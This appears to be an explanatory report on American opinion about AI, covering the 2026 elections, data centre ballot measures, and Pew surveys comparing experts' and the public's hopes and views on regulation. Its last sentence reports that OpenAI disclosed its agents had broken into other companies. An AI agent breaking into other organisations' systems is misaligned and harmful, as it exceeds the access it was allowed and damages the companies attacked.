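Analysts disagree about how much AI mattered in the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argued that AI played a role but did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democratic victories partly to the party's use of anxiety about AI and technology.

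The best evidence that AI played a larger role in how people voted is an NBC exit poll, which *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) cites from Politico. In the poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But a voter can have several major factors, and a major factor doesn't necessarily change the voter's choice. A lifelong Democrat who disliked data centres could truthfully call them a major factor and still vote as usual. The question also combined AI with data centres, so it can't show how many voters cared about the pace of AI.

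Many voters who wanted slower AI also had little basis for choosing a party on that issue. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that six weeks before the election, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. Democratic candidates evidently still saw an opportunity. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis which found that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races had aired advertisements against technology companies or data centres.

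Voters were much clearer when they could decide one issue at a time. Gage counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres, 40 of which went against the industry. These results fit the earlier polls, although the level of opposition in those polls varied with the answer options. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found 49% opposed to new data centres in their area and 30% neutral, while Quinnipiac, which reported no neutral answers, found 65% opposed.

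People may vote against a data centre for reasons other than slowing AI. Among opponents in Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise, though the pollster offered only those three reasons. Blocking data centres could still slow AI. Hashim cites a warning from the bank Goldman Sachs that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data centre capacity. Companies could respond by building elsewhere. A shortage of computing power would delay useful products as well as dangerous research, and it would not provide the inspections or safety tests that practitioners want.

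## Why experts are more hopeful than the public, and where both want regulation

AI experts in the United States are much more hopeful about AI than other Americans, yet most people in both groups worry that the government will regulate it too little. The best evidence comes from two 2024 surveys in which Pew Research Center asked experts and the public many of the same questions. Experts' knowledge, what they stand to gain and their demographic makeup may each explain part of the gap in hope. Differences in trust in companies and government explain very little of it.

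### How Pew found the experts

Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults from August 12 to 18, 2024, and 1,013 AI experts from August 14 to October 31. It found the experts through 21 AI conferences and excluded 29 people based on screening questions about residence and work.

Few experts answered the first invitations in August. Pew waited until the academic year had started, rewrote the invitation to emphasize the topic more, and tested a $25 gift card on half of a group of 400 people before adopting it for the full survey. The gift card may have attracted people without strong opinions about AI, and the new wording may have attracted people with them.

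Of the experts who took part, 74% were men, 66% worked at a college or university and 21% at a private company. Half were Asian, and 40% were students. Pew did not weight the experts' answers, so the results represent only those who replied. If women were less willing to respond than men, for example, the results underrepresent women's views.

### How far apart the two groups are

The table shows the share of each group who gave the hopeful answer. The rows from medical care to elections are about AI's effects in the United States over the next 20 years, and each of those questions went to about half of each sample.

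| Hopeful answer | Experts | Public | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% | 36 |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% | 52 |
| Positive for the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% | 39 |
| Positive for medical care | 84% | 44% | 40 |
| Positive for how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 |
| Positive for the economy | 69% | 21% | 48 |
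| Positive for school education | 61% | 24% | 37 |
| Positive for personal relationships | 22% | 7% | 15 |
| Positive for the news people get | 18% | 10% | 8 |
| Positive for elections | 11% | 9% | 2 |

The experts were, however, more likely than the public to expect AI to harm elections (61% compared with 50%) and the news (56% compared with 51%). *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI), also reports that in a different survey, 53% of experts and 55% of US adults expected AI to damage mental well-being by 2035.

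Experts are more hopeful than the public about AI's effect on jobs, but more of them still expect losses than gains. Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years* found that 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 5% expected it to create more. Among experts, the figures were 39% and 19%. Yet 73% of experts thought AI would improve how people do their jobs. These predictions are compatible if AI makes work more pleasant or productive for people who keep their jobs.

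A third of the public did not know whether AI would benefit or harm them, compared with 9% of experts. Among those who had an opinion, 36% of the public and 84% of experts expected to benefit. This gap of 48 points is only slightly smaller than the 52-point gap with the undecided included, so the public's indecision is not the main reason for the difference.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a smaller gap in a newer survey, conducted from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Of those who answered a similar question about AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years, 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public expected it to be positive. The experts' figure is almost the same as in the Pew survey, but the public's is more than twice as high.

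This is weak evidence that the public has become more hopeful. The summary of the study doesn't explain how the panel recruited its members of the public, and people who agree to answer detailed forecasting questions may be unusually interested in technology. Gallup and Quinnipiac both found that Americans' opinions of AI got worse between 2025 and 2026.

### What both groups think about regulation

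Pew asked experts and the public whether they were more concerned that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. The two groups gave almost the same answers, despite their very different expectations of AI.

| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 56% | 58% |
| Government will go too far | 28% | 21% |
| Not sure which concerns them more | 16% | 21% |
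| Little or no confidence that government will regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
| Little or no confidence that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
| Would like more control over AI in their own lives | 57% | 55% |

The two-point difference in the first row is smaller than the margin of error for comparing the samples, about 3.5 points. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reverses the two groups' "not sure" figures in its text, but the full results show 16% for experts and 21% for the public.

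Some people who expect AI to do good also want rules for it. Since 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country and 56% feared too little regulation, at least 12% must have held both views, and the true share is probably much higher. Someone who expects AI to improve medicine may want regulation because a disaster could turn patients and politicians against the technology.

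But the question doesn't show what kind of regulation people wanted. Someone who fears that the government will do too little might want labels on synthetic images, a licence for every frontier model or a development pause. Agreement on this question is therefore much better evidence that people support some additional rules than that they support any of the bills now before Congress.

At least 20% of the public must have both feared too little regulation and lacked confidence that the government would regulate effectively. Both answers may reflect the same doubt, because officials who don't understand AI may write weak rules and enforce them badly. A university expert who told Pew that members of Congress "don't understand it at all" still considered regulation very important. The proposals to put government evaluators inside AI companies depend on the government's ability to regulate effectively,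 which most experts and most of the public doubted.

Majorities of Democrats (64%) and Republicans (55%) feared too little regulation. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to lack confidence in the government (70% compared with 54%). Both surveys took place while Joe Biden was president, so some respondents may have been judging his administration rather than the government's ability in general, and their answers may have changed since.

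In other surveys that Stanford HAI collected, 41% of Americans thought federal regulation would not go far enough, 27% thought it would go too far, and about a third chose neither. More people feared too little regulation than too much in all 50 states. Only 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54% worldwide and 81% in Singapore. Learning about AI therefore does not inevitably make people doubt regulators, and Americans' doubts may come from other areas of politics.

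### Whether experts are hopeful because they know more

Experts may be more hopeful than the public because they understand AI better and can see that many fears about it are mistaken. If this were the main reason, experts would be less worried than the public about most harms, and people with similar expertise would largely agree.

Experts are less worried than the public about some harms but not others. In McClain and colleagues' results, 25% of experts and 56% of the public were extremely or very concerned about job losses. But the shares were similar for people getting inaccurate information from AI (70% of experts and 66% of the public) and for biased decisions (55% of each group). Experts were also more likely than the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% compared with 33%) and lawyers. Knowing more about AI seems to change which harms people expect, and sometimes to make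 them more pessimistic.

There is better evidence that experience makes people see more benefits. Nearly all experts (98%) had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. Among users, 61% of experts and 33% of the public found chatbots extremely or very helpful. Experts may ask better questions, or do work that chatbots are good at, such as writing code.

The public also expects AI to improve more slowly than experts do. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median dates of 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public for when a model will complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. For the end of 2026, the public predicted that models would manage 3-hour tasks at that success rate, and experts predicted 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, with more than seven months of 2026 left, the evaluation group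 METR measured an early version of Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes, slightly above the public's prediction and close to the experts'.

Someone who thinks AI will stay weak has little reason to expect it to cure diseases or to fear that it will take over. So the difference in how fast experts and the public expect AI to advance better explains why experts foresee larger effects than why they think those effects will be good.

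#### The objection to blaming ignorance

O'Donovan and colleagues point out that social research has found flaws in the deficit model, the idea that public mistrust comes from ignorance. They also cite earlier studies of nanotechnology and synthetic biology in which the public saw higher risks and lower benefits than scientists did. This gap therefore predates the current debate about AI and does not depend on anything specific to chatbots.

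The reason for the objection is that people can agree on the facts and still have different things to lose. In the Pew surveys, 73% of experts and 73% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of cashier jobs. A cashier who worries about this agrees with most experts, and learning how language models work would not make her more hopeful. She might want to know whether her employer plans to replace her and whether she could find another job, and AI experts have no special knowledge of either.

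Despite this objection, knowledge of AI may affect people's opinions. Some people might change their minds if they saw a chatbot explain a medical test result well. None of the surveys could measure this effect, because none taught a random half of its participants about AI and then compared the two halves' opinions.

#### The certainty trough

Some sociologists expect close knowledge of a technology to make people less sure of it. Donald MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough" in a 1998 essay that O'Donovan and colleagues cite. The people who make a technology see its uncertainties more clearly than committed users, who are one step removed from it. Outsiders who distrust the technology are also uncertain. The trough is the low point where committed users fall on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology.

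For example, an engineer who trained a model may remember which safety tests gave confusing results and which ones the team ran out of time to repeat. A manager who builds a product with the model sees only the final scores, so may be more confident than the engineer despite knowing less.

The theory predicts how sure people are of their views, not how hopeful those views are. It could explain why some people who build frontier models warn about them, but not why experts as a group are more hopeful than the public.

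O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their survey of AI researchers supports a closely related idea, "distance lends enchantment". Their main evidence is that the researchers named a wide variety of worries. This shows that the researchers disagreed with one another, but each may still have been quite certain. The survey also had no comparison group of committed users, who are essential to the theory.

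The Pew surveys are consistent with one part of the trough, since 16% of the public were unsure how AI would affect the country, compared with 6% of experts. But this difference could also arise if the public had thought about the question less. Pew did not separate people who make AI from people who only use it. Its comparison of universities with companies is a poor substitute, because both may employ people who design new training methods and people who apply finished models to tasks such as insurance claims.

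A proper test of MacKenzie's claim would compare staff who train frontier models, engineers who build products with them, and ordinary customers. Each person could give a range for how likely AI is to cause serious harm. If MacKenzie is right, the engineers' ranges should be the narrowest.

### Whether experts are hopeful because they gain more

AI experts have more reason than most people to welcome AI's success, since it can bring them higher salaries, research grants and prestige. If this explains their optimism, the gap between experts and the public should be widest on questions about how AI will affect respondents' own lives, and the experts who gain most should be the most hopeful.

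The first prediction fits the data. Experts were 52 points more likely than the public to expect a personal benefit, but 39 points more likely to expect a benefit for the country. The second is harder to test. In the Pew results tabulated below, experts at companies were somewhat more hopeful than those at universities.

| Group | AI will be positive for the United States | More excited than concerned | Expect to benefit personally |
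|---|---|---|---|
| All experts | 56% | 47% | 76% |
| Experts at companies | 63% | 54% | 80% |
| Experts at universities | 55% | 45% | 75% |
| Male experts | 63% | 53% | 81% |
| Female experts | 36% | 30% | 64% |
| All US adults | 17% | 11% | 24% |
| Men | 22% | 15% | 31% |
| Women | 12% | 7% | 18% |
| Adults aged 18–29 | 21% | 19% | 33% |
| Asian adults | 31% | 24% | 44% |

With about 210 company experts and 670 university experts, a difference between the two groups must be roughly 8 points to be unlikely to be due to chance. The differences in the first two columns are about that size, but the five-point difference in the third is too small to mean much. Even if all three differences are real, university experts were still 38 points more likely than the public to expect a positive effect on the country. But AI professors also benefit when the field does well, so comparing them with company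 staff can't show how much self-interest matters overall.

Two results suggest that it is not the whole explanation. 50% of experts predicted fewer jobs for software engineers, about the same share as the public, so they expected job losses in their own line of work too. The 2026 panel also included superforecasters, people with an exceptionally good record of predicting events, who don't have to build AI to qualify. Of these, 69.8% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, a larger share than among the AI experts. Superforecasters may share other advantages with experts, such as a good education and secure work, which would help them adapt to AI.

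### Whether the groups simply contain different people

Men are more hopeful about AI than women, and most of the experts were men. If half the experts had been women, and men and women had each answered as they did, about 50% of experts would have expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, instead of 56%. By this estimate, gender accounts for about 6 points of the 39-point gap between experts and the public.

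Race and age may also matter. Half the experts were Asian, and Asian adults were much more hopeful than other Americans, although Pew's figure for Asian adults covers only English speakers. Recalculating the public's answer as if the public had the same makeup as the experts would give an estimate of the combined effect.

| If the public matched the experts on | Share of the public expecting a positive effect |
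|---|---|
| Nothing (the actual result) | 17% |
| Age | about 18% |
| Gender | about 20% |
| Race and ethnicity | about 24% |

If these effects simply added up, the total would be about 28%, half the experts' 56%. Gender, age and race would then explain roughly 11 points of the gap and leave 28 unexplained. Female experts were also more hopeful than men in the general public, a difference that no such adjustment can remove.

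Pew did not report how views varied with income or education, so their effects are harder to estimate. Education could matter a great deal, because 86% of the experts had done postgraduate study. Suppose one in seven US adults has a postgraduate degree. Those adults could be just as hopeful as the experts, at 56%, if only about 10.5% of everyone else were hopeful, because

(1/7) × 56% + (6/7) × 10.5% = 17%.

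Such a steep difference between people with and without a postgraduate degree seems unlikely, but the published results do not rule it out. A survey of lawyers, doctors and engineers outside AI would show whether AI experts are hopeful because they work on AI or because they are highly educated and well paid.

The gap between male and female experts also suggests that knowledge doesn't explain every difference in opinion. Both groups had published or spoken at AI conferences, yet they were 27 points apart on AI's effect on the country. Female experts were more worried than male experts about bias, misuse of data and inaccurate information. Among the women, 27% thought that AI's designers take women's views into account, compared with 50% of the men. The women may have noticed problems that affected them more often, or they may work in parts of the field that study AI's harms.

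### Whether experts trust institutions more

Experts have only slightly more confidence than the public in companies and the government. In the Pew surveys, 55% of experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence in companies, and 53% and 62% had little or no confidence in the government. People have more reason for hope if they expect companies to behave well and governments to step in when companies misbehave, but a difference this small probably doesn't explain much of why experts are more hopeful.

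Differences in confidence this small can't directly produce a 39-point gap in hope. If experts and members of the public with the same confidence in companies were equally hopeful, the 4-point difference in confidence could explain at most 4 points of the gap, even if everyone with confidence were hopeful and everyone without it were not. By the same calculation, confidence in the government could explain at most 9 points.

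Many experts at universities evidently think AI will do good even though they distrust the companies developing it. Sixty percent of them lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39% of company experts, but they were only 8 points less likely to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country.

Distrust may still affect experts and the public differently. An expert who doubts a company's promises can test its product or choose another one, while a patient may not know that a hospital is using AI. In the Pew surveys, 38% of experts were comfortable with how much control they had over AI in their own lives, twice the share of the public. People who feel able to protect themselves can be hopeful about companies they do not trust. Rules that let patients refuse an AI system or challenge its decisions might reduce the gap between experts and the public more than reassurance from experts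 would.

### Why a hopeful profession produces stark warnings

AI experts can be more hopeful than the public even though AI researchers and company leaders have signed warnings about extinction, because the signers are a small part of the profession. Pew found that 20% of experts, compared with 35% of the public, thought AI was extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years. If that share applied to all 8,377 potential experts whom Pew identified, nearly 1,700 would hold this view, more than the number who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day. A worried minority could therefore fill a long list of signatures even if the profession as a whole is not pessimistic.

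People can also have both high hopes and high fears. About 41% of the AI scientists surveyed by Bao, Calice and Brossard expected both high benefits and high risks. A researcher who thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will cure many diseases and a 10% chance that it will kill everyone could tell Pew that she expects a positive effect and still sign a statement about extinction. Her neighbour, who expects to lose his job and has never thought about extinction, would give Pew a negative answer but might see no reason to sign. Pew's question about the most likely overall effect does not measure how bad each of them thinks the worst case could be.

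Dario Amodei, who wants slower progress but opposes a complete halt partly because of AI's great benefits, is a real example of this combination.

The word "expert" also refers to different people in different sources. Most of Pew's experts worked at universities, and the 2026 panel included economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, whereas the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* worked for AI companies. Headlines about hopeful experts and headlines about frightened ones may both be accurate because they may describe mostly different people.

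Opinions may also have changed between the surveys and the warnings. Pew surveyed its experts in 2024, almost two years before *Pacing the Frontier*. The 2026 panel's similar answers suggest that experts were still hopeful in the weeks after Anthropic revealed what Claude Mythos could do. But that survey closed in May, two months before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies.
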